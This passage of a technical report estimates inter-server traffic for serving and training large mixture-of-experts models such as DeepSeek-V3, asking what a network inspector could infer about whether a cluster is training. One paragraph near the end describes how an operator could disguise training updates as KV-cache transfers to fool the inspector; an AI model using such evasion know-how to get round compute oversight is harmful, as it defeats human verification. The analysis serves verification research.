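Some operators avoid most of the traffic between servers. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a deployment of DeepSeek-R1 on H20 chips with 96 GB of memory each. Eight of these chips can hold the whole model, so each prefill replica fits on one server and sends no expert traffic over the scale-out network. For decode, the operators spread the experts over 16 chips on two servers, and each server produces 5,700 tokens per second. If half of a token's experts are on the other server and each gets its own copy of the token,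 a chip sends 3.6 GB/s to the other server. With only one copy per token, it would send 0.9 GB/s. A load balancer also places experts to reduce this traffic further. The same model can therefore produce from zero to 28 GB/s of traffic per chip between servers, depending on the chips and the layout.

### The gradient exchange

Training also has to synchronize gradients, which serving never does. The published settings allow a rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3. For most of the run, a training step covered 15,360 sequences of about 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. The 2,048 chips processed 3.16 million tokens per second between them, so a step took about 20 seconds. (The 2026 estimate of gradient traffic assumed 10 seconds.)

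DeepSeek divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and the experts of each stage over 64 chips. The routed experts contain about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters, so each of the 16 × 64 = 1,024 chips holds 0.64 billion of them. The remaining 17 billion parameters are divided only between the 16 stages, which adds 1.1 billion per chip. With 2,048 chips in total, two chips exchange gradients for each expert parameter, and 128 do so for each of the other parameters. By the formula for a ring exchange, each chip has to send about 2.8 billion values per step. At four bytes each, this is 11 GB every 20 seconds, or 0.6 GB/s.

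DeepSeek's pipeline schedule keeps two copies of the parameters, which could roughly double this figure. Even so, the gradient exchange is less than a tenth of the traffic a chip sends to the experts. The activations and gradients that pass between pipeline stages add even less, about 0.4 MB per token in total.

In the earlier dense-model estimates, gradients accounted for all of the traffic between pods because each pod held a whole replica. In the training of DeepSeek-V3, most of the total traffic an inspector would measure on the scale-out network is tokens going to experts and back, as it would be in serving. The gradients are still far too large for a 1 Mb/s link, but the inspector would have to separate them from the other traffic before using them as evidence of training.

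### What a counter on the network could record

Suppose the inspector has a counter on the scale-out port of every chip. It records the number of bytes in each direction and, if it also reads packet headers, their destinations, but not the content. Since the average rates are so close, she would need some other difference to tell the workloads apart.

The size of a single exchange differs a great deal. Analytics Vidhya gives an output speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a chip that produces 1,850 tokens per second serves about 88 users at once, if every pass yields one token for each. A dispatch in decode then comes to

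88 × 8 × 7,168 bytes ≈ 5 MB

per chip, in line with the few megabytes that Si and colleagues gave for serving at Meta. If a chip in training handles one sequence of 4,096 tokens at a time, it sends about 103 MB to other servers in each dispatch. At 50 GB/s, the two transfers last about 0.1 and 2 milliseconds. A counter could tell them apart if someone read it every fraction of a millisecond, but not if someone read it once per second, since a decode replica completes more than 2,000 such exchanges in that time. Prefill is the harder case, because it can process thousands of tokens at once and would then look like training even to a fast counter.

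An inspector can see group size only if the counter records destinations. Training does not always use the larger groups. DeepSeek spreads the experts of a layer over 64 chips in training, 32 in prefill and 144 in the later decode layout. Unlike serving groups, training groups also exchange gradients with each other, which connects all 2,048 chips in one network. The inspector would have to follow the traffic over at least one full training step to see this.

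The direction of the traffic does very little to distinguish serving from training. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the all-to-all exchange of ordinary expert parallelism as symmetric, since every chip both sends and receives tokens. This applies to DeepEP, the communication library released by DeepSeek. In training, incoming and outgoing data also balance over the forward and backward passes combined. The ratio of combine to dispatch traffic doesn't distinguish the two uses either, because combine sends twice as many bytes as dispatch in both.

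Decode has to be fast because a user is waiting for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware for the model, calculates how fast it could be. With 32 tokens per chip, nine experts per token and a 50 GB/s link, the two exchanges in a layer take

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 121 µs.

The calculation doubles this, because two small batches take turns on each chip, and applies it to all 61 layers. A pass then takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 68 tokens per second even if computation takes no extra time. On an NVL72 rack with 900 GB/s per chip, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Training has no such deadline, and a chip can compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. Someone who only counts bytes could only infer a deadline from short, frequent exchanges, which prefill also lacks.

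Differences in load between chips may be more useful to her. In training, DeepSeek keeps the experts about equally busy by adjusting the router's correction after every step. In serving, how busy each expert is depends on what users ask. DeepSeek makes extra copies of the busiest experts, 32 in the prefill layout, and reviews the selection about every ten minutes. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, its list of published software, includes a load balancer for this purpose. Liu and colleagues point out that the load in serving can also be uneven because some chips may have more or longer requests to handle than others. Counters on individual ports could show these differences as unequal totals, but operators have a strong interest in evening out the load because the slowest chip delays all the others.

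### Tensor parallelism between servers

A dense model can produce similar amounts of traffic if the operator splits its layers across several servers. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 chips in two servers, the all-reduces in a decode step for 64 users send about 315 MB in each direction between the servers. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, they add up to 39 GB.

Both amount to 4.9 MB per token in each direction, or nearly 10 MB in total. The model therefore sends about as much data between servers per token as DeepSeek-V3 does in decode. Training the same model in the same layout would at least double this traffic because of the backward pass.

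Operators usually keep these exchanges on the scale-up network, mainly because of the delays. Even if the two servers used all eight of their 50 GB/s links at once, the 39 GB would take about 0.1 seconds, and the chips would be idle for much of that time. In decode, the amounts are so small that the time to start each transfer matters more. Mirzaei and Mitra model the communication time per layer as

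T = k (P − 1) [α + M / (P β)],

where k is the number of all-reduces per layer, P the number of chips, α the fixed delay for each transfer, M the message size and β the bandwidth. With two all-reduces, 16 chips and 80 layers, the fixed delay occurs 2,400 times for every generated token. If it were 5 microseconds, the delays alone would add up to 12 milliseconds per token. With eight chips in one server, they would add up to 5.6 milliseconds, and probably less, since transfers within a server also start faster.

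DeepSeek trained its model without tensor parallelism, which its technical report calls "costly". In its 2024 prefill layout, it split the attention layers over only four chips to limit the overhead of splitting them. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, recommends expert parallelism for models that need several servers, because each chip can work on its own experts without combining partial results with the others. An inspector is therefore more likely to find all-to-all exchanges than all-reduces between servers, in both serving and training.

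### How much time chips spend on communication

Zeng, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *DisagMoE*, a paper from ByteDance and two American universities, trained MoE models on 64 H800s in eight servers. Communication took up to 50% of a training step. In another test, with four experts per token, the share of time spent on all-to-all exchanges rose from 22% on one server to nearly 78% on eight. For a Qwen-3 model on eight servers, subtracting the reported shares for attention and feed-forward computation leaves about 52% for communication with sequences of 4,000 tokens and 36% with sequences of 32,000. Longer sequences reduce the share because attention computation grows with the square of the length, whereas traffic grows in proportion to it.

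For serving, Mirzaei and Mitra measured tensor-parallel decoding and found that communication between GPUs can take 30 to 40% of the total time. Zhu and colleagues report that communication takes 32.4% of decode time for GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model. These shares are lower than the highest ones for training, but the studies used different models, chips and networks, so the comparison does not show that serving involves less communication.

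*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* gives a much higher figure. In its simulations of DeepSeek V4 Flash, communication took an average of 0.526 seconds and computation 0.024 seconds, which puts communication's share at 95.6%. The averages cover 192 combinations of network, layout and software settings, and the slowest combination took 20.6 times as long as the fastest. An operator would avoid the slow combinations, so the figure is weak evidence about real services, but it does show that inference on a poorly chosen network can consist almost entirely of waiting for data.

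The share of time spent on communication also doesn't measure how many bytes are sent. Thousands of tiny messages can delay a chip as much as one large transfer, and communication that overlaps with computation may add no time even while it fills the link. DeepSeek claims to have hidden nearly all of the communication in training this way, but the cable still carried the 13 GB/s.

### Software built for both workloads

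The exchanges are similar enough that the same software can carry them out. A post on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes DeepEP as a library for the training and inference of MoE models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that in prefill, the chips exchange tokens by the same method as in training, over InfiniBand to the right server and then over NVLink to the right chip. Only decode uses direct transfers. An inspector who learned which library a cluster runs, or recognized how it sends data, would still not know what the cluster is for.

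Meta has developed a library for both training and inference on its own chip, the MTIA 300. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that training usually needs high bandwidth because many chips exchange large amounts of data. The library reaches up to 940 GB/s within a rack. Inference often involves fewer machines and smaller messages, so Meta added a faster path for it, on which an exchange takes less than 6 microseconds. Each chip has eight 800 Gb/s connections to the scale-up network and two to the scale-out network, whichever workload it runs.

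This evidence supports the distinction between large transfers in training and small, urgent ones in decode, but it comes from a different kind of model. Meta built the MTIA 300 mainly to train systems that rank and recommend content. The remark about fewer machines does not fit DeepSeek's decode replicas, which spread their experts over more chips than the training groups do.

### One token over a 1 Mb/s link

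The cap of 1 Mb/s suggested in 2024 was meant for the connection between pods that each hold a whole replica. If the boundary ran through a replica of DeepSeek-V3 instead, and all of the expert traffic had to cross it, a single token would take

9,977,856 bytes / 125,000 bytes per second ≈ 80 seconds.

The separate capacity in each direction would not help, because in every layer the chips have to finish the dispatch before the results can return. An answer of 500 tokens would take 11 hours, even with no other users on the system. With a cap of 10 Mb/s, the highest default that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend, it would still take more than an hour. DeepSeek's users normally get a new token about every 0.05 seconds, so an answer of that length takes about 25 seconds.

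An operator could reduce the delay by splitting the replica between only two pods and sending one copy of each vector to the other pod, however many experts the token needs there. This would cut the traffic to 1.25 MB per token, which would take ten seconds to send at 1 Mb/s.

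## Calculations and tests of KV-cache transfer between prefill and decode machines

DeepSeek runs prefill on groups of 32 chips and decode on separate groups of 144, and each group holds a full set of weights. The KV caches sent between these groups are therefore traffic between model replicas. Per chip, this traffic can be as large as the gradient exchange in a training run, but it varies with users' requests and usually runs in one direction.

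### Why operators separate the two phases

In prefill, a chip applies each weight it reads from memory to thousands of tokens at once, so computing speed limits this phase. Memory bandwidth limits decode, because the chip rereads the weights and the KV caches for every new token and does little arithmetic with them. If both phases share a chip, one long prompt delays other users' answers.

MoE models make this worse, because decoding chips have to wait at the expert layers for chips still processing prompts. *Prorsa* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured idle times of up to 26% from this waiting with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an MoE model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Separate machines also let the operator choose a layout for each phase. In the same tests, a server processed prompts fastest when the experts were spread across 16 GPUs, but generated text fastest with 32, except for the longest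 texts.

Ojewale (2026), in *NetKV*, traces prefill–decode disaggregation to DistServe, a 2024 research system. Splitwise, also from 2024, sent the cache layer by layer to overlap the transfer with computation. Mooncake, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI built for its chatbot Kimi, added a store of KV caches spread over many machines. According to Ojewale, every major serving program, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Dynamo, now supports disaggregation. *ASAP* (2026) calls it standard practice in production, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DualPath*, a paper from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, call it the de facto architecture.

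People who build tools for disaggregated serving have some reason to describe it as normal, so records from real services are better evidence of whether it is. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) analyzes a week of records from one application at Alibaba. DeepSeek and Moonshot have described their own systems, so at least three large operators use disaggregated serving.

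Disaggregation doesn't always help. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey, the benefit depends on the mix of requests, the cost of the network and the size of the system. NVIDIA recommends disaggregation for Dynamo when prompts are more than eight times as long as answers. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports a median prompt-to-answer length ratio of 69.7 in requests from a large production service. Reasoning models write long answers, and *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that one prefill and one decode instance served them worse than machines that handled both phases. That may be only because the even split left the prefill instance with too little work. Operators can therefore have good reasons not to disaggregate, so an inspector should not expect KV transfers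 in every serving cluster.

### The size of a KV cache

For ordinary attention, the size of the cache is

bytes per token = 2 × L × h × n × b,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, L is the number of layers, h the number of key–value heads, n the number of values per head and b the bytes per value. Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. With 80 layers, 128 values per head and two bytes per value, each token takes up

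2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one compressed vector per token and layer, from which the chip can recover the keys and values of all heads. By the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this vector has 512 numbers, and another 64 encode the token's position. At two bytes each, this gives

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes,

or 4.7 times less than for Llama. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, puts the saving from this kind of compression at about 4.5 times for another model.

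The table's calculations use a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the length of a long collection of book chapters or a medium-sized code base. The 1 Mb/s link matches the limit suggested in 2024 for traffic between pods.

| | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache per token | 327,680 bytes | 70,272 bytes |
| KV cache for 100,000 tokens | 32.8 GB | 7.0 GB |
| Average rate at one such request per second | 32.8 GB/s | 7.0 GB/s |
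| Transfer time at 400 Gb/s | 0.66 s | 0.14 s |
| Transfer time at 1 Mb/s | 3.0 days | 15.6 hours |

At about four characters per token, the same prompt is about 400 KB as ordinary text and would cross the 1 Mb/s link in 3.2 seconds. The times at 400 Gb/s assume the full nominal speed of 50 GB/s. Yoon and Yu measured 32.5 GB/s over such a link, and at that speed the Llama cache would take one second to transfer. If each GPU holds a slice of the cache and has its own link, the GPUs can send their slices in parallel, which shortens the transfer but doesn't change the total amount of data.

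Newer models have smaller caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes an internal trillion-parameter Moonshot model in which three out of four layers keep a fixed-size state instead of storing data for every token. Its cache for 128K tokens (131,072) is 2.4 GB. Interpolating between the reported sizes gives about 1.9 GB for 100,000 tokens, which would still take four hours to transfer at 1 Mb/s.

### Average rates per chip

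How much of this traffic one chip causes depends on how fast it processes prompts. DeepSeek's published averages come to about 4,030 newly computed tokens per second per prefill chip, so the 100,000 tokens per second in the table would keep 25 chips busy. Each chip produces

4,030 × 70,272 bytes ≈ 0.28 GB/s

of KV cache. Prefill machines may also have to pass on the cache of tokens they did not compute, because they loaded it from storage. Counting those tokens as well, a chip handles about 9,200 per second, which makes 0.65 GB/s. The earlier estimate for the gradient exchange in training DeepSeek-V3 was 0.6 GB/s per chip, or up to twice that. The serving figure would halve if DeepSeek stores the cache in an 8-bit format, but the two kinds of traffic between replicas are clearly of the same order of magnitude.

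*Prefill-as-a-Service* allows the same comparison for other models. It measures how long a server with eight H200 GPUs takes to process prompts of different lengths and divides the cache size by that time. At 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produces 60 Gb/s of cache per server and Qwen3-235B produces 33 Gb/s, or 0.9 and 0.5 GB/s per GPU. Both use grouped-query attention in every layer. Four hybrid models, which combine a few full-attention layers with more efficient ones, produce between 2.6 and 8.3 Gb/s per server. The lowest rate for any model and prompt length is 0.82 Gb/s per server, which is 820 times the 1 Mb/s limit.

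Coding agents can push the rate much higher. An agent calls a tool, appends the result to a long text and asks the model to continue. Yoon and Yu cite a trace of such sessions in which the median context had 66,700 tokens, of which only 1,100 were new. The prefill machine processes only the new tokens, so it finishes quickly, but it must send the cache for the whole context if the scheduler picks a decode machine that doesn't have it yet. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s, each GPU would need to send a median of 28.6 GB/s to finish the transfer within the prefill time. This is more than twice the 13 GB/s that a chip sent to other servers on average while training DeepSeek-V3, though it lasts only a fraction of a second per request. The prefill times come from 33 measured runs, but the network was simulated.

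The scheduler strongly affects traffic between replicas, so two services with the same model and the same users can produce very different amounts of it. In the simulation, only 7.6% of turns required moving the whole cache when the scheduler kept each session on one decode machine. Yoon and Yu also cite a test of the serving program llm-d in which about half of the cache on the decode side had come from prefill machines.

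On slow networks, the transfer can take longer than the prefill. In *SMARTGEN*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran disaggregated serving on rented Alibaba Cloud servers with L20 GPUs. Several prefill GPUs fed one decode GPU over a single 25 Gb/s link, and sending the cache for 48,000 tokens took up to 6.5 times as long as computing it. Yoon and Yu found a transfer-to-prefill time ratio of 1.10 (the median of hourly averages) in the Alibaba records, so the problem is not confined to cheap rented machines.

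Ojewale had no access to a GPU cluster and simulated 64 H100s with links of 25 to 100 Gb/s between servers, using the arrival times and prompt lengths of real requests to Mooncake. When the scheduler assigned decode machines in rotation, transferring the KV cache for long prompts with retrieved documents took 0.99 of the 1.97 seconds before the first token. With Ojewale's method, which prefers nearby machines and uncongested links, the transfer took 0.62 seconds. The simulator's computing times come from published benchmarks and match one of them only to within 25%, so the share of time spent on transfers is approximate.

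*Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet's main standards body, states that inference now uses data-center network capacity on a scale comparable to training. The DeepSeek figures agree with this, but the draft offers it as an introductory remark, not a measurement, and several contributors work for network equipment makers.

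### How a cache travels

A transfer starts when a request needs it, and its size depends on the length of the prompt. One vLLM connector waits until prefill is complete and then fetches the whole cache at once. Mooncake sends the cache for each layer as soon as that layer is finished. For the 100,000-token prompt, this would mean 80 pieces of 410 MB for Llama, or 61 pieces of 115 MB for DeepSeek-V3. The pieces are sent at fairly even intervals, so a recording of one or two seconds could look like the regular exchanges in a training pass. The sequence stops when the prompt ends. The next prompt may have a different length, and its cache may go to a different machine.

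The prefill machine typically writes the KV cache directly into the decode machine's memory, without involving the decode machine's processor. Calabria and colleagues give the packet format for RoCE v2, a protocol for such writes whose packets standard tools can record. The header at the start of each write contains the length of the block, so a monitor could add up these lengths to get the size of a transfer without reading the cache itself. The monitor couldn't identify a KV-cache transfer from the type of operation alone, however, because chips in decode often use the same kind of direct write to send tokens to experts.

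A gradient exchange, by contrast, sends roughly equal amounts of data in both directions and is the same size after every step. Ojewale describes training communication as periodic and known in advance, whereas KV transfers arrive at random and go to different destinations.

Some newer systems make KV transfers less distinctive. SMARTGEN relies on the model using some parts of the cache much more than others. The prefill machine first sends the parts expected to matter most, based on past requests. The decode machine then requests missing parts while it generates text, and the remainder follows whenever the network is idle. In the hardware tests, this reduced the wait for the second token by up to 4.3 times. On the network, each request would appear as an initial burst followed by small exchanges in both directions and a background flow that fills the gaps, rather than as one large transfer.

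### Shared caches and repeated prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long document or the history of a conversation. Operators keep the KV cache of these prefixes to avoid recomputing it, but GPU memory is too small to hold it all. *CALVO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cache for ten million tokens takes up more than a terabyte, even for a model with only eight billion parameters. Operators therefore combine the ordinary memory of many servers into a shared pool. When a request arrives, the serving program finds the longest stored prefix that matches, copies its cache from the remote server to the local one and then into the GPU, and computes only the rest.

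Wang and colleagues tested this on hardware, with one GPU server and one memory server joined by a 400 Gb/s link. For questions about documents averaging 28,000 tokens, loading the cache took over 90% of the time to the first token. One request needed 0.361 seconds for loading and 0.019 seconds for computing. Loading would take a smaller share of the time with a larger model that takes longer to compute. But loading a cache could still cut the wait by more than 88% compared with processing the whole prompt again, which explains why operators accept the traffic.

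These pools connect replicas that otherwise wouldn't communicate. *LMCache* (2025) describes software that stores caches permanently and moves them between serving engines. One replica can process a contract in the morning, and another can load the resulting cache in the afternoon to answer a different user. Unlike training replicas, these two don't need the exchange, because the second could process the contract again and give an equivalent answer with more computation.

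Agents depend most heavily on stored caches. In the coding tasks that Wu and colleagues recorded, sessions averaged 157 rounds, with a mean context of 32,700 tokens and 429 new tokens per round. Almost 99% of each prompt was already in storage. Loading the caches saturated the prefill machines' storage links, while the decode machines' links were mostly idle.

DualPath therefore lets a decode machine read the stored cache and send it to the prefill machine layer by layer over the fast network between GPUs. The prefill machine computes the new tokens and returns only their part of the cache. With the DeepSeek-V3 sizes calculated above, about 2.3 GB would go from decode to prefill and 30 MB would come back. On the usual route, the prefill machine reads from storage and sends everything to the decode machine. Both routes send the whole context across the network between GPUs once, but the stored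 part travels in opposite directions. The scheduler switches between the routes depending on the load. In tests, the system processed up to 1.87 times as many offline requests as before.

### Caches sent between data centers

Until recently, KV caches were so large that prefill and decode machines had to be in the same building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates that 512 H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 on prompts of 32,000 tokens would have to send 3.8 Tb/s. Ring-2.5-1T, a hybrid model with a trillion parameters, would need only 170 Gb/s, which a dedicated line between data centers could carry.

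The paper then examines a service split between two clusters connected at about 100 Gb/s. The first cluster has 32 H200s and only does prefill, for prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens. The second has 64 slower H20s, which process the shorter prompts and generate all the answers. About half the requests go to the first cluster, and their caches use 13 Gb/s of the connection on average. The arrangement handles 54% more requests than 96 H20s in one place, or about 15% more for the same money. These results come from a mathematical model that uses measured prefill times and cache sizes. They show that the connection would be fast enough, but they do not come from a service handling users' requests.

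*An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) proposes a network that would store and distribute KV caches across clouds and data centers, much as content-delivery networks do for web pages. The proposal is a vision for future systems, and no one has tested it.

If such services become common, traffic between distant data centers will be weaker evidence of a distributed training run. The 13 Gb/s (1.6 GB/s) from 32 GPUs is over 100 times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimated for a pod of 128 GPUs using a low-communication training method.

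### Direction and timing as evidence

An inspector who wants to recognize KV transfers has to distinguish them from several other kinds of bulk traffic.

| | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Mostly from prefill to decode, sometimes back | Grows with the prompt | With each request |
| Gradients | Both ways, in equal amounts | Fixed by the model | Every training step |
| Copy of the weights | From one source to every replica | Whole model (671 GB for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits) | When a replica starts or the operator updates the model |
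| Checkpoint | From the training machines to storage | Weights and training state, often several terabytes | At intervals during training |

If each replica fits on one server, the differences are easy to see, because KV transfers are the main traffic between servers and the prefill servers send far more than they receive. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, counters that record only totals would not reveal the imbalance. A prefill chip exchanges about 15 GB/s with the experts on other servers, in both directions, and the KV cache adds 0.3 to 0.65 GB/s to the outgoing side, or 2 to 4% of the total. Differences in load between chips could easily hide that. The inspector would also have to record destinations to separate the traffic between the prefill and decode groups from the traffic within them.

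Timing distinguishes serving from training best when there are few requests. A single prefill machine's transfers are irregular, unlike those of a training job that synchronizes every 20 seconds. In a busy cluster, hundreds of overlapping transfers add up to a fairly steady flow, and the irregularity is visible only in individual transfers. The inspector could still check whether many machines start sending at the same moment, since ordinary serving doesn't require prefill machines to finish their prompts together.

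Model weights, like KV caches, travel one way and in bulk, so they are easier to recognize by size and repetition than by direction. Every replica receives the same number of bytes, whereas two KV caches are rarely the same size. A monitor on the GPU network can miss checkpoints, because they may travel over a separate storage network. Wu and colleagues describe a standard NVIDIA design in which each server has eight 400 Gb/s links for traffic between GPUs and a separate link for storage. The storage network carries training data, checkpoints and stored KV caches. Training should mainly write large files there and agent serving should mainly read, although decode machines also save the cache of the text they generate.

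A cluster that transfers KV caches may be training a model with reinforcement learning rather than serving users. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers or agent sessions, another program scores them, and the training machines then adjust the weights. Lou and colleagues used prefill–decode disaggregation for the generation phase, which can take up to 70% of the time, on 16 servers with eight GPUs each. This made the phase 1.11 to 4.05 times faster. While the model is generating text, the traffic is the same kind as when serving users.

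An inspector can recognize a training job that generates text by the new weights it copies to the generating machines after each update. Sessions still running at that point need a new KV cache, because the old one was computed with the previous weights, so a wave of prefill work follows. An ordinary service has no reason to replace its weights every few minutes, so this pattern would be stronger evidence of training than any single transfer.

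An operator who wants to deceive the inspector can make training updates look fairly similar to KV transfers. The compressed update of 8.12 GB that Scher and Thiergart considered for low-communication training is as large as the Llama 3 70B cache for a prompt of 25,000 tokens. The operator could send it at an irregular time, split it into layers and label one group of machines "prefill" and the other "decode". Training would still eventually require the two groups to send each other updates. A strictly one-way connection would prevent this, but it would also block DualPath's reverse route and the small requests that SMARTGEN sends back. Lou and colleagues also switch machines between prefill and decode as demand changes, which reverses the usual direction of traffic for those machines.

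Comparing the traffic with a log of requests would be a stricter test, since the model and the prompt length determine the size of a cache. The simulator in *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) predicts transfers in this way. When checked against machines running SGLang, its predictions of how long a transfer between prefill and decode took were off by an average of 4% for one model and 10% for a larger one. However, the inspector would have to know which prefixes were already in a cache. She would also have to trust the log, since an operator could invent long prompts to account for the extra bytes.

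## Deployment reports on how many accelerators one model replica uses

The amount of traffic between servers depends on how many chips one replica uses, and published figures for the same model differ widely. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that DeepSeek-V3 "required at least 320 GPUs" for decode. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) describes tests of the same model on eight H200s.

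The eight H200s are close to the memory minimum, the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights with some room for KV caches. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 320 GPUs as the "minimum deployment unit" for decode. Of these, 256 hold one routed expert each, and the other 64 hold shared experts and extra copies of busy ones. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 GB, which fits on nine 80 GB H800s, so DeepSeek did not need 320 GPUs for memory. It used the larger unit to combine fast answers with high throughput, so 320 was its estimate of the economical size, the number of chips at which a replica serves users most cheaply.

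A third number, the fleet size, is the total number of chips serving the model across all replicas, and it grows with demand. DeepSeek's daily input and its speed per prefill server, both given earlier, imply about 95 busy prefill servers on average, or about 24 replicas of 32 chips (DeepSeek varies the number of servers over the day). An inspector who knew only the fleet size could not work out how many chips exchange data with each other in every layer.

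### The memory minimum for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more recent open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of its 61 layers has 384 routed experts, and an expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers. The routed experts therefore contain

61 × 384 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 1.547 trillion parameters,

which leaves about 53 billion for the rest of the model. In *ISER-MoE* (2026), a study of load balancing, researchers served the model in NVFP4. This format stores each number in four bits and adds an eight-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so it needs 4.5 bits per number. If the experts use this format and everything else takes one byte per parameter, the weights come to

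1,547 GB × 4.5 / 8 + 53 GB ≈ 923 GB.

Seven H200s with 141 GB each, or twelve H800s, can hold that. Since both chips usually come in servers of eight, the practical minimum is one H200 server or two H800 servers. At one byte per parameter, the minimum rises to two H200 servers or three H800 servers.

One H200 server would have about 205 GB left for KV caches and working memory. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache for a million tokens at about 2% of the size needed with a common form of grouped-query attention, which works out at 5 GB for a model with 61 layers. The server could therefore hold the caches for at most about 40 texts of that length.

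Operators can use fewer than the minimum number of accelerators by keeping some parameters in a server's ordinary memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables called Engram. The tokens themselves determine which table entries the model needs, so the software can fetch those entries ahead of time. Each token needs 2 × 3 × 2,048 one-byte values, or about 12 KB, which is far less than the expert traffic. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports running this model on eight GPUs with the tables in ordinary memory.

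The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs even less hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports serving it on four AMD MI250 accelerators in one server. The software treats each accelerator as two devices with 64 GB of memory each, and earlier runs used only four of the eight devices. Each of these replicas fits on one server, so it can generate text without traffic between servers.

### Published deployments

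DeepSeek soon changed its estimate of the economical size. The March 2025 layout that Analytics Vidhya summarizes uses 144 GPUs for decode, less than half the earlier number. Each decode GPU holds two routed experts and a copy of the shared one, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* states that the newer models largely inherit V3's serving software, but neither its inference section nor that of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a chip count.

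The best-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's system used 96 H100s. LMSYS tested prefill on 32 of them and decode on 72. These add up to more than 96 because the engineers ran each phase separately, assuming that the other had unlimited resources. NVIDIA's *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s* contains a sample configuration with the same split, which takes 104 GPUs on 13 servers. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a later deployment of Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model on 128 H200s, a total that covers both prefill and decode. vLLM's report on wide expert parallelism on H200s gives the throughput per chip but not the size of a replica.

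The newest tests mostly use racks with fast links between all chips. *ISER-MoE* ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, with up to five prefill replicas feeding one decode replica. *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared decode groups of 4 to 64 GPUs on a GB200 NVL72 for three other Chinese models. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) instead calculates decode speed for a DeepSeek-V3.2-style model on two H20 servers, using network speeds measured on that cluster.

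| Year | Model | Hardware | Chips for prefill | Chips for decode | Kind of source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 32 | 320 | Operator's report | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3/R1 | H800 | 32 | 144 | Summary of operator's report | Analytics Vidhya |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 32 | 72 | Developers' benchmark | LMSYS |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | H20 | 8 | 16 | Operator's report | LMSYS |
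| 2025 | Kimi K2 | H200 | 128 in total | Included | Developers' benchmark | LMSYS |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 family | H200 | Not given | Not given | Developers' benchmark | vLLM |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | Huawei Ascend | 80 | Same chips | Operator's test | Li and colleagues |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 style | H20 | Not studied | 16 | Research calculation | *Think Before You Grid-Search* |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB300 NVL72 | 8 | 16 or 32 | Research test | *ISER-MoE* |
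| 2026 | Qwen3, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 | GB200 NVL72 | Not studied | 16 to 32 (best of 4 to 64) | Research test | Fu and colleagues |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MI250 | 4 | Same chips | Research test | *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPUs | 8 | Same chips | Research test | *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* |

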